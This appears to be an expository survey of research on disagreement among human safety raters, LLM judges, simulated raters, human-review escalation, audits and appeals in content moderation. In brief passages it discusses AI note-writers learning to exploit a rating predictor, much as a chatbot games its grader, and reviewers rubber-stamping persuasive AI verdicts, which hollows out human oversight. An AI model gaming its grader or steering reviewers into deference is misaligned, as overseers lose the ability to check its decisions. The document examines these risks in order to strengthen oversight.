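*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of disagreement. Raters may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly. The rule may be unclear, as when a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a lesson may quote some. Or raters may understand the rule but disagree about what is harmful. Better training helps with mistakes and better wording helps with unclear rules, but when people disagree about harm, someone has to decide whose view counts.

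The simplest check for mistakes is to ask the same person twice. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) did something close to this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 students judge pairs of chatbot answers to 720 prompts, with two students on each pair. The students scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better answer in each pair. Students' direct choices matched the ones implied by their scores only 60% of the time, although most mismatches involved a tie in one format. Two students who strongly disagreed about an item in one format usually did not in the other, with an overlap of about a quarter between the two sets of strong disagreements. A firm difference of opinion should have shown up both times, so much of the disagreement came from the format or from chance, perhaps because the instructions asked about "quality" without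 defining it.

Asking a rater the same question twice does not catch a mistake they make every time. Oesterling and colleagues look for such mistakes by inferring each rater's rule from their labels. Software lists features of each conversation, such as a mention of a weapon or a chatbot changing the subject. A simple model then finds the combinations of features that best predict when the rater says "unsafe", and the researchers compare these with the combinations that predict the experts' labels. As a test, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as acceptable in one run and drugs as acceptable in another, and the method recovered the difference from the labels alone.

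When applied to human ratings of chatbot conversations, the method found raters who answered "unsafe" whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied well. This was a mistake, because they had been instructed to judge only the reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe. The researchers attribute these disagreements to the rule, which did not cover either case.

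A team can test for an unclear rule by clarifying it and seeing whether the disagreement goes away. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend doing this in small pilot studies before the main labelling starts. However, a detailed rule can also make raters agree even though people's views still differ. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who classified television programmes by violence and worked so hard on getting raters to agree that they ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights. The raters had applied the definition consistently, but few viewers would have accepted the result.

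Raters who disagree because they hold different views are usually sure of their answers, whereas raters facing a confusing post are not. *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (Alacam, Hoeken and colleagues, 2025) found that asking hate speech raters how confident they were helps to tell the two apart, and that eye movements gave further clues. Views may also vary between demographic groups. In one of the chatbot conversations, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded warmly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to rate this unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, raters with a college education called it unsafe and those with a high school education or less called it safe. Oesterling and colleagues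 do not claim that age or education causes such differences, and with so many groups and only 350 conversations, some differences will have arisen by chance.

Unclear rules and differences of views are also hard to separate, as the researchers acknowledge. One sentence can clarify the rule on changing the subject, but whoever writes it first has to decide what a good reply to a flat-earther is.

### What a majority vote discards

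Suppose 100 people rate two posts about a minority group, and 20 of the raters belong to it (the numbers are invented).

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Group members who find it violating | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Other raters who find it violating | 32 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| All raters who find it violating | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Majority label | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A majority vote gives both posts the same label as a post that all 100 people accept. It discards the size of the minority and, for Post B, the fact that nearly everyone in the group objected.

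Most datasets have only three or five raters per item, so the majority label depends partly on chance. If 40% of people find a post violating, a random panel of three will label it violating 35% of the time, and a panel of five 32% of the time. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites a study in which researchers collected 100 new answers to each of the language-inference questions they selected. The new majority differed from the old label on 25% of the questions from one dataset and 32% from another.

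Oesterling and colleagues compared each demographic group with the overall majority and found that most groups had their own rules for conversations that the group considered unsafe and the majority did not. They suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that a model would flag anything that any group finds harmful. But their method learns only reasons for calling something unsafe, so adding rules can only make the standard stricter. A stricter standard would help the group members who object to Post B, but not the woman in the earlier example who used a reclaimed slur for her friends, because her group thinks the majority forbids too much.

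### Scoring a classifier against people

Scoring a classifier against majority labels also overstates how often people agree with it. Suppose everybody gives the same label to 700 of 1,000 posts, and people split 60 to 40 on the other 300. A classifier that always matches the majority scores 100%. But if a randomly chosen person judges each post, they will agree with the classifier on all 700 undisputed posts and, on average, 180 of the others. That is 88% agreement, the highest average possible for a classifier that gives one answer per post.

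Gordon and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a correction for classifier scores in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. To avoid penalising a classifier when a rater had clicked the wrong button, they first estimated how often people would repeat their own answers, and used this to separate stable opinions from noise. They then compared the classifier's output with each person's stable opinion instead of the majority label. For comments rated as toxic or not, the correction lowered the classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. No classifier could recover all of the lost 0.22, because people with opposite opinions can't all be satisfied. The correction shows how many people will think a decision is wrong, a number the company might reduce by changing the rule or giving users their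 own settings.

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues proposed an open way to decide such cases. Their system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new post. The designer specifies a jury, such as twelve people, six of them from the group under discussion. The system fills the jury with matching raters, predicts their votes, and reports the verdict and the dissent. With the invented figures above, a jury that mirrors all 100 raters would cast about five votes against Post B, and the post would stay up. A jury with six group members would cast seven on average, and the post would come down. Post A would stay up with either jury. Practitioners who tried the system chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the verdicts.

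Jury learning makes explicit the choice of whose ratings decide, which a majority vote leaves implicit in how raters are recruited. It doesn't determine which jury is right, so a designer who already wants Post B removed can pick a jury that will remove it. The jurors are also predictions based on labels that real people gave to other posts, so they never meet or see the post.

### When raters may give only one answer

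A 60 to 40 vote can also include people who could have gone either way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. A rater may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for a sarcastic reply, depending on how one reads the criteria, but the form accepts only one. People then fall back on some habit, such as choosing the milder label when in doubt, and a language model may have a different habit.

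This can lead a company to choose the wrong judge. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are clear. Both labels are reasonable for the other 40, but human raters habitually choose "not toxic".

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answers labelled correctly | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Label for the other 40 | Toxic | Not toxic |
| Score when people had to pick one label | 60% | 90% |
| Score when people could pick both | 100% | 90% |

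Judge 2 scores higher on the usual test because it shares the raters' habit, even though only Judge 2 makes real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to tick every label they consider reasonable, and comparing judges with those sets of answers. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the new method. The two methods should mostly agree when few items are ambiguous.

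Letting raters tick more than one label also helps the company interpret a split. If most of the 100 people who rated Post A would have ticked both labels, the company can write a clearer rule and few will mind. If 60 ticked only "acceptable" and 40 ticked only "violating", a clearer rule will disappoint the people who chose the other label.

### GPT-4 and the 112 raters

To test whether a model can predict disagreement, researchers need many ratings of the same item. Aroyo and colleagues published such a dataset, DICES, in 2023. Its smaller part has 350 conversations in which people were told to discuss sensitive topics with LaMDA, a Google chatbot. A separate, deliberately diverse group of raters judged the chatbot's replies for harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and polarisation. A reply counts as unsafe if it fails on any of the five. Oesterling and colleagues later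 studied these conversations.

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, used the ratings of 112 people who had each rated all 350 conversations. For every conversation, they calculated the share of people who had called it unsafe, then measured how well each rater's judgments correlated with that share. The median person's correlation was 0.51. GPT-4's was 0.59, higher than that of four in five people.

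The average of three people's ratings, however, reached 0.72. A standard formula for averaging raters, applied to the median person's 0.51, predicts the same figure for three people and 0.64 for two. By this formula, GPT-4 was equivalent to about one and a half raters. The remaining gap reflects different standards rather than human inconsistency, since the averages of two random halves of the group correlated at 0.95. GPT-4 passed 27 replies that most people considered unsafe, and in 17 of these the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and received a bland answer. It failed 21 replies that most people accepted, mostly because the chatbot had stereotyped a group or had not condemned a hateful remark.

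The researchers then asked GPT-4 which of two groups had found a conversation more unsafe, comparing white raters with Black, Asian and Latino raters in turn. Its answers had almost no correlation with the real differences. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 112 raters were spread over five racial categories, or about 22 people per category. On an evenly split conversation, chance alone would typically make two groups of that size differ by 15 percentage points, which no model could predict. There may also have been few real differences to predict. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined four datasets and found many items that polarised raters in two older toxicity collections, but few in DICES. Movva and colleagues also found that how closely raters matched GPT-4 often varied as much within a group as among raters in general.

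### Do newer models know when people will split?

Lu and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, on the tweets with five labels each. The last column of the table is calculated from the split in those labels. In a three-to-two split, for example, three of the five people match the majority.

| Split among the five people | Tweets | GPT-4o matches the majority | A random one of the five matches it |
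|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4,535 | 94% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 3,156 | 81% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 3,062 | 60% | 60% |

On the tweets that divided people, GPT-4o matched the majority as often as one of the people did. The researchers describe the falling accuracy as an inability to resolve subjective cases, but it is hard to see what resolving them would mean. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this doubt with data from 14 studies, in which models agreed less with people, and with each other, on texts that had divided people.

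The charge of overconfidence is better supported. When Lu and colleagues ran the same model repeatedly at different temperatures, it mostly gave the same verdict even on the three-to-two tweets, with a kappa above 0.75 between runs. The models also leaned towards "offensive". On the three-to-two tweets that the majority had called inoffensive, the models agreed with the majority only 46% of the time. A platform that used such a model would remove a lot of disputed speech, and a system that sends only uncertain cases to people might miss these disputes because the model's verdicts are so consistent.

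Running a model repeatedly may be a poor way to find the cases on which people disagree. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found at best a weak correlation between the spread of a model's own judgments and the spread of human ratings, and none for some qualities, such as how wordy an answer is. Asking the model what percentage of people would choose each label works better. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared the two methods on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On items people had disagreed about, asking for a percentage gave the better estimate in 98% of comparisons.

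Even so, the estimates were poor. Ni and colleagues picked items on which between a third and a half of the raters were in the minority. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models' percentages were off by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the task and on how the model reasoned. Answering "50%" every time would never have been off by more than 17 points. Choosing that answer would have required knowing in advance that the items were divisive, which the models seem not to have recognized.

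Models trained to reason at length did even worse, beating their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on the divisive items. They had been trained on problems with one checkable answer, such as mathematics. In 85% of the 40 examples the researchers read, the reasoning model's answer treated the guideline as one that everyone would apply in the same way, while the ordinary model's answer considered people with different backgrounds. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when models were asked to estimate what share of a group would find a comment toxic. With reasoning switched on, some models drifted towards deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. That is useful for enforcing a written rule, but a model that does it well may be bad at estimating what people would say.

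How far models fall short also depends on the question. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, and three people rated the same answers. The models' agreement with people was 88% of the people's agreement with each other on whether an answer did its task well, which raters can largely verify. It was 58% and 66% on two more subjective questions.

Human ratings can close much of the gap. Lyu and colleagues measured how far a model's spread of ratings lay from the human spread on 14 tests, using a distance that is 0 for identical spreads and about 0.83 for spreads with nothing in common. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, started at 0.565. Adjusting only the model's output percentages to fit human data reduced this to 0.377. The researchers' own method, which learns small corrections to the model's internal activity as it processes an item, reduced it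 to 0.352. The simpler method thus achieved nearly nine tenths of the improvement. Both methods learned from individual people's ratings, which most datasets discard after the vote. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, too, a small model trained on thousands of human labels was off by only 9 to 15 points on four of the five sets of divisive items, though by 25 on hate speech.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well predict disagreement better. Testing this will require a new set of items, each rated by many people.

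### Simulated raters

If a model can predict what a group thinks, a company might stop asking the group. Amin and colleagues make the best case for this. They point out that a single person is a poor guide to a group's average opinion, even a member of the group reporting honestly. If a share p of the group finds a comment toxic, the average squared error of an estimate based on k members' answers is

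p(1 − p) / k

while the error of a model's estimate is

bias² + variance

A model gives nearly the same answer each time, so its variance is small. It is more accurate than an individual rater whenever its bias is small compared with the disagreement within the group.

They tested this on 120 online comments that at least 50 members of each target group had rated for themselves. Other people and several language models guessed what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. A single model's guess was closer than a single person's for every group. For women, the model's guess was about as accurate as averaging the direct answers of three to five women. People guessing about a group tended to underestimate how many members would object, and women guessing about men did especially badly.

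This is an improvement for a company that would otherwise ask one or two people per item, but three to five answers are still few. If every comment split a group 60 to 40, the average of three to five members' answers would typically be off by 22 to 28 percentage points, and so would a model of equal accuracy. Asking 50 members would cut the error to about 7 points. Running the model 50 times would hardly help, because its bias would stay the same. Comparing the model with careless or unqualified people would also make the model look better than it is, as Calderon and colleagues warn about their own replacement test.

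The model's advantage shrinks for groups that are harder to recruit, which are the ones a company would most like to simulate. On DICES, the error of an open OpenAI model rose steadily as the description of the group became more specific, and was generally higher for less common racial groups. Part of this increase may be due to measurement error, since narrower groups contain fewer raters and their measured averages are less reliable. But there is other evidence that models do worse on such groups. Human guessers were significantly better than most of the models at predicting on which comments men and non-binary people would differ, a task close to the one GPT-4 failed in 2024.

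The average rating is also the easiest result for simulated raters to match. A simulated panel that gets the average right can still be wrong about how people's ratings are split, and Ni and colleagues' results suggest that it often will be. A company could reasonably use simulated raters to find posts that may offend a group, or to supplement a small survey, if it keeps checking them against real people, as Amin and colleagues recommend.

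### Community Notes

Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), lets volunteers attach corrections or context to misleading posts. It divides the work between people and AI differently from a simulated panel. In 2025 X began letting AI systems write notes, but only people could rate the notes, and a note appeared under a post only if enough people who usually disagree with each other had found it helpful.

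The system works out who usually disagrees from past ratings, without asking about anyone's politics. In simplified form, it fits the ratings with

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous rater u tends to be, f_u is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and f_n is how strongly note n appeals to one end of that scale. What remains, i_n, is the support that shared viewpoints do not explain. The note appears if i_n is high enough.

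For example, suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 the other. One note gets votes from 90% of the larger side and 10% of the smaller, or 74 votes in total. A second note gets votes from 70% of each side, or 70 in total. A simple majority vote would favour the first note. The formula's last term accounts for most of the gap between the two sides, so the first note is left with about 50%, the support it would have if the sides were equal in size, while the second stays at 70%.

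This avoids the main weakness of a majority vote, since the larger side can't win by numbers alone. But each side has something close to a veto, so an accurate note on a bitterly disputed subject may never appear, and most proposed notes don't. The scale also reflects whatever divides the raters most. If the 20 group members in the earlier example were spread evenly across the two political camps, they would have no veto over Post B, and a jury with reserved seats would do more for them.

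X could in principle also use its years of past ratings to predict how people would rate a note, and publish a promising one within minutes instead of waiting for volunteers. The predictions might be good, but AI writers would then learn to produce notes that get high predicted ratings, including notes that real people would reject, much as a chatbot in training learns to exploit its grader. Collecting fresh ratings from people limits this problem.

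### Predicting a view and giving a say

Amin and colleagues accept that in some settings the people affected should decide directly, even if a model could estimate their average opinion more accurately. If a model correctly predicts that 18 of the 20 group members find Post B violating, the platform can still leave the post up.

But the company can do the same after paying 20 real people for their ratings. It writes the question, chooses the raters and decides how much their answers count, even though human labelling is often described as including a group's voice. Jury learning makes these choices visible but leaves them with the designer. Community Notes gives raters more power because volunteers' ratings determine which notes appear under a post, although X still sets the formula.

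A group has a say only if its answers change the outcome under a rule that the platform can't quietly ignore, such as a public commitment to review any post that most members of the targeted group find demeaning. A simulated panel could trigger that rule faster, but the platform would then control both the rule and the group's answer. The real members could not change their minds, object to the question or refuse to take part.

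## Choosing which cases a person sees

A large platform can't ask even one person about most posts. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, describes automated systems that decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires human review, while people mostly measure how well those systems do. A platform that still has people review some individual cases needs a way to choose which ones.

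### The escalation rule

Let p be the chance that the automated rater is wrong about an item, h the chance that a person would be wrong, C the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of a review. Leaving the item alone has an expected cost of pC. Sending it to a person costs c for the review plus hC for the person's possible mistake. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

(p − h) × C > c

Suppose a person's error rate is h = 0.03, a mistake costs C = 20 and a review costs c = 1. If the machine's probability of being wrong about an item is p = 0.10, review saves (0.10 − 0.03) × 20 = 1.4 on average, which is more than it costs, so the item goes to a person. At p = 0.02, the person is more likely to be wrong than the machine, so review would cost money and add mistakes. The break-even point is p = h + c/C = 0.08. Between 0.03 and 0.08, a person would make fewer mistakes than the machine,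 but the savings would be less than the cost of review.

C varies widely between items. If C is 200 instead of 20 for a missed credible threat, the break-even point drops to 0.035. People again have to decide how bad a missed threat is compared with a wrongly removed joke. The company has some control over h because it can have several reviewers vote. Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three trained reviewers scored 2.7 to 3.4 F1 points higher than a single reviewer, depending on the policy, but three reviewers cost three times as much.

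The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows p, and the platform has only an estimate, usually from the model itself. Suppose an item's true p is 0.20. Reviewing it would save 0.17 × 20 = 3.4, more than twice as much as reviewing the item at 0.10. But if the model's estimate of its chance of error is 0.01, the rule won't send the item to a reviewer.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) combined several signals to try to get a better estimate. Their language model answers with a single digit: 0 for no violation, 1 for a violation, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the guideline's definition is inconclusive. The researchers record the probability the model gives its top answer, that answer's lead over the second most likely one, and how widely the probability is spread across the answers. They also have the model rate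 its own confidence. A simple regression, trained on items with known labels, uses these signals to estimate the chance that the model is right. Having the model reason step by step first made it more confident without making its confidence more informative, so they left that step out.

The researchers tested the method with nine models on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results on about 900 decisions on the texts, 150 of them wrong. The numbers of errors caught are calculated from the published F1 scores. The two cost columns apply the escalation rule's prices to those numbers, assuming, as the researchers do, that reviewers make no mistakes.

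| Method | Reviews | Errors caught | Cost if C = 1, c = 0.64 | Cost if C = 20, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Gap between the top two answers | 331 | 117 | 245 | 991 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | 105 | 140 | 1,048 |

The predictor found nearly as many errors as the simple signal with less than half the reviews. Bachar and colleagues report that costs fell by 71%, from $132 to $38, but their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it drops the charge for a missed error and then subtracts the same amount again. If each saving is counted once, at their ratio of prices, the predictor is 43% cheaper than the simple signal and only 7% cheaper than no review.

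That ratio makes a review cost 64% as much as a mistake, so a review pays only if the model is more likely to be wrong than right. The researchers estimated the cost of a mistake from the customers a business would lose, which leaves out most of the harm to the people who see or write the posts. At the prices in the last column, review is plainly worthwhile, and the cruder signal comes out slightly ahead because it catches 12 more errors. (A company with those prices would reset both cut-offs.)

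On the videos, the predictor cut reviews for GPT-4o mini from 107 to 80 and the reported cost from $37 to $22, but for three open models it was no cheaper than the best simple signal.

The two "inconclusive" answers also suggest who should get the item. A video with a missing transcript lacks evidence, and Bachar and colleagues would send it to a senior reviewer. If the guideline has conflicting definitions for different regions, reviewing posts one at a time won't help much, and the item should go to the people who write the policy. This division is sensible, though a senior reviewer without the transcript may be no better off than the model. The experiments showed that the two answers help predict errors, but did not test whether the model chooses correctly between them.

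### Better probabilities, same queue

Models also differ in whether they mostly flag harmless items or miss harmful ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models and four specialised safety models on the same 1,400 or so items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. A platform that used a model like OLMo and sent only flagged posts to a second reviewer would never find most of its mistakes. Meta's second review had this gap in the Brazilian case.

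All six general-purpose models were overconfident. A standard remedy is to divide the model's raw score by a fixed number, the same kind of temperature that controls randomness in a model's answers. If P is the stated confidence, the corrected confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here are three invented items with T = 3.

| Item | Stated chance of error | Corrected chance of error |
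|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 32% |
| B | 1% | 18% |
| C | 0.1% | 9% |

With a break-even point of 8%, only item A goes to a person before the correction, and all three go after it. Calibration therefore affects how many items the team should review. But if the team has time for only one item, it reviews A either way, because the correction never changes the order. The item with a true p of 0.20 and a stated p of 0.01 moves up to 0.18 along with every other item the model rated 0.01, most of which may be fine. It reaches a person only if the team can review all of those items.

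To test how useful it is to rank items by the model's confidence, Hu sent people the half the model was least confident about and measured its error rate on the other half.

| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but its confidence was the least useful for choosing what to review. After people had reviewed half the items, it was still wrong on a quarter of the rest. These are mostly small models from 2024, and the confidence scores of stronger ones may rank errors better, but no large platform could review half of its content. Bachar and colleagues' predictor has an advantage over temperature scaling here because it combines several signals and can therefore move an item up the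 queue.

### What the reviewer adds

Even a well-ordered queue is useful only if the person reviewing it does better than the model. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on a fact-checking task. They had an AI fact-checker search the web and rate each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, repeating the process 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common rating. Crowdworkers rated the same sentences, and careful human raters supplied the reference labels.

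The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of the crowdworkers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the crowdworkers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to the crowdworkers and leaving the rest to the AI raised accuracy to 89.3%. These figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the crowdworkers were wrong about 18% of the time and the AI about 8%, so sending those to the crowdworkers too would have lowered accuracy.

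Sentences that were hard for the AI were harder for people too, and h in the escalation rule has to reflect this. If h is set to the crowdworkers' average error rate of 19.4%, the rule predicts that review would remove about 56 errors from the 280 sentences, but review removed about 30.

Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
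|---|---|---|
| Search results only | None clear | None clear |
| Search results and selected quotations | Helped | None clear |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | None clear | None clear |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Helped | Harmed |
| Verdict and confidence score | Helped | Harmed |

When raters saw quotations but no verdict, they were right 79.3% of the time on cases the AI got right, compared with 71.3% without help. On cases the AI got wrong, they did no worse than without help. With the full explanation, they were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong. The opposing arguments didn't mislead raters, possibly because they were so long that raters ignored them.

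*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In the escalation rule, h would then equal p, so the review would gain nothing and still cost c. Yet the company's records would show that a person had approved the decision.

With quotations and more raters per sentence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that part of that gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practised raters without help brought the system to 90.3%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the AI's full explanation with its verdict and confidence made raters worse. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same data they used to test it, so the exact gains might not hold elsewhere.

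The task was checking facts, but showing a verdict first is probably also dangerous when reviewers apply a content policy. Kath and colleagues describe models that summarize long comment threads and video transcripts for reviewers and draft explanations of decisions. A thread summary is close to the form of help that worked. A draft explanation contains a verdict, so it would be safer to produce one after the reviewer has decided.

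At 91.3% accuracy, the system still got roughly 170 sentences wrong. The AI had been confident in its ratings of about 125 of these, so no reviewer saw them, and better assistance for reviewers could not have corrected them.

### Random checks of confident decisions

To find such mistakes, a company must have people review a random sample of the decisions its model is confident about. The escalation rule would send none of these decisions to a person, since the stated p is below h, but reviewing them shows whether the stated p is accurate. Appeals reveal some confident mistakes, but as Agarwal and colleagues point out, only sampling provides information about the decisions that nobody contested.

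If a share q of confident decisions is wrong, a random sample of n contains nq mistakes on average. If a particular kind of mistake affects a share r of decisions, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Suppose that 1% of confident decisions are wrong, and that one decision in 5,000 is wrong because the model doesn't recognize a new coded insult.

| Random sample | Mistakes in the sample, on average | Chance that it includes the coded insult |
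|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2% |
| 300 | 3 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 86% |

A sample of 1,000 is enough for a rough estimate of the overall error rate but will probably miss the insult. Even if a sample of 300 decisions contains no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 1%, or 100,000 wrong decisions a day on ten million daily posts.

The auditors' own mistakes also matter. In a sample of 1,000 decisions with 10 real errors, an auditor who wrongly disputes 3% of correct decisions (h = 0.03) will dispute about 30 of the 990 correct ones, so three quarters of the apparent errors are the auditor's. An expert can sort out the 40 disputes with fairly little effort, but won't see mistakes that the auditor and the model share. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the reviewers who handle appeals share them too, fewer appeals will succeed, so audit disputes and successful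 appeals will both fail as warning signs. They suggest using varied evaluators, adversarial test sets and fresh samples, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it.

The sample a person checks has to be random. For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), one of the researchers checked an AI judge by relabelling the first tenth of each validation set instead of a random tenth. In one set, the first 22 rows contained five of the seven true positives, so, as the paper acknowledges, the agreement figures don't describe the set as a whole.

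A company also has an incentive to keep its audits small. Suppose it promises an error rate of at most 3% and the true rate is 5%. An audit of 100 decisions that finds 5 mistakes has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the company can say the result is consistent with its promise. If it audits 1,000 decisions and finds 50 mistakes, the interval is about 3.7% to 6.5%, and the audit shows that the company broke its promise. Agarwal and colleagues want someone outside the company to set the sample size and make similar choices in advance.

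### Easy cases and hard cases

The escalation rule and the audits both assume that each item has a correct decision. When people disagree about an item because their values differ, p and h have no clear meaning, and a company needs a reason other than accuracy to send the item to a person.

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, proposes one standard for easy cases and another for hard ones. When the answer is clear, users want decisions that are correct, fast and transparent. In hard cases, a platform should earn acceptance by giving good reasons and letting the people affected take part. Huang compares this with the US Supreme Court, which decided 43 free speech cases in 20 years and was divided in 26 of them. The losing side is expected to accept the ruling because of how the court reached it.

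Huang lists four things that can make a case hard, with an example of each.

- The context may be unclear. "Cheesehead" is an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, but a Dutch reader may know it as a wartime slur.
- The rule may be vague. Facebook removed a post with a quotation attributed to Joseph Goebbels under a rule against "praise" and "support" for dangerous people, and the rule gave no examples of either.
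- Rules may conflict, as when Facebook removed the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam as child nudity, then restored it for its historical importance.
- The wording of a rule may work against its purpose. Facebook removed a comment calling someone a "cowardly bot", and the Oversight Board agreed that this followed the rule but overturned it under the company's own values and human rights law.

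The proposal is persuasive about the napalm photograph, where better data would not settle the conflict. It fits "cheesehead" less well, because who said it to whom is a matter of fact, and a well-argued decision that gets this fact wrong is still a bad one. Judging decisions by their reasons would also let a platform write those reasons after deciding. Huang considers it a strength that language models can write good explanations once a person has supplied the outcome. Such an explanation may satisfy the user, but it may not be the reviewer's actual reason.

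In Huang's workflow, a language model in practice determines which cases count as hard, within limits that the company sets. Older classifiers handle the less disputed categories, such as copyright. The language model screens the contested ones, such as hate speech, and sends people the cases on which its confidence is low. Managers can change the confidence threshold.

A model's low confidence is a poor guide to which cases people disagree about, as Huang concedes and Lu and colleagues' results on tweets suggest. Meta's classifier let through the Brazilian post with the monkey emoji, so that post might have counted as an easy case. Huang also suggests treating a case as hard when a person and a model disagree about it, but that works only for cases a person has already seen.

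Under this proposal, when the model classifies a post as "easy", the person who wrote it gets a quick answer and little explanation. A platform could limit the model's power over this classification by publishing conditions under which a case always goes to a person, such as a conflict between two of the platform's rules, however confident the model is. The model would still have to detect the conflict. Random audits could check whether it does if several people reviewed each sampled "easy" decision and judged both whether it was correct and whether a reasonable person might dispute it.

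## Appeals and the right to a human decision

Random audits find mistakes in decisions that nobody contested, whereas an appeal begins when someone contests a decision, usually the author of a removed post and sometimes a person who reported a post that stayed up. An appeal can correct that decision and also give the company evidence of a fault in the rating process. Fixing the fault helps people who never appealed, but a company can be good at correcting individual decisions and still fail completely to fix the faults that appeals reveal.

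### The cartoon in the matching bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. The cartoon imitated the national police crest, with three officers beating a person on the ground and the words "Baton and Kick" in Spanish. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the comment, which had three views and which nobody had reported.

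The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the cartoon's removal to a matching bank, a stored list of hashes that software compares with users' images. A human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations, and the software then removed identical copies across the platform. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed.

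The user appealed. Meta kept the comment down but changed its reason from the rule on dangerous organisations to the rule on inciting violence. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong. Of the 215 users who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 won.

The 98% figure is a good record of correcting individual decisions, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. The successful appeals automatically alerted Meta's engineers around the time the comment came down, yet a month later the company still had not reviewed the entry. Meta acted only after the Board took the case, when it also reversed the removals that nobody had appealed and the resulting penalties. Meta barred the Board from publishing how many there were.

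The software did what people had set it to do. A person made the first mistake, and Meta's reviewers upheld it when this user appealed. The 210 correct decisions didn't correct it, because each restored a single post and left the bank entry unchanged.

A simple rule could have led someone to look at the cartoon again after five appeals instead of 215. Under this rule, the software pauses a bank entry when at least three of the first five appeals against it succeed. If reviewers wrongly grant 5% of appeals against a correct entry, the rule pauses that entry about once in 900 cases. If 98% of appeals succeed, the rule is almost certain to pause the entry.

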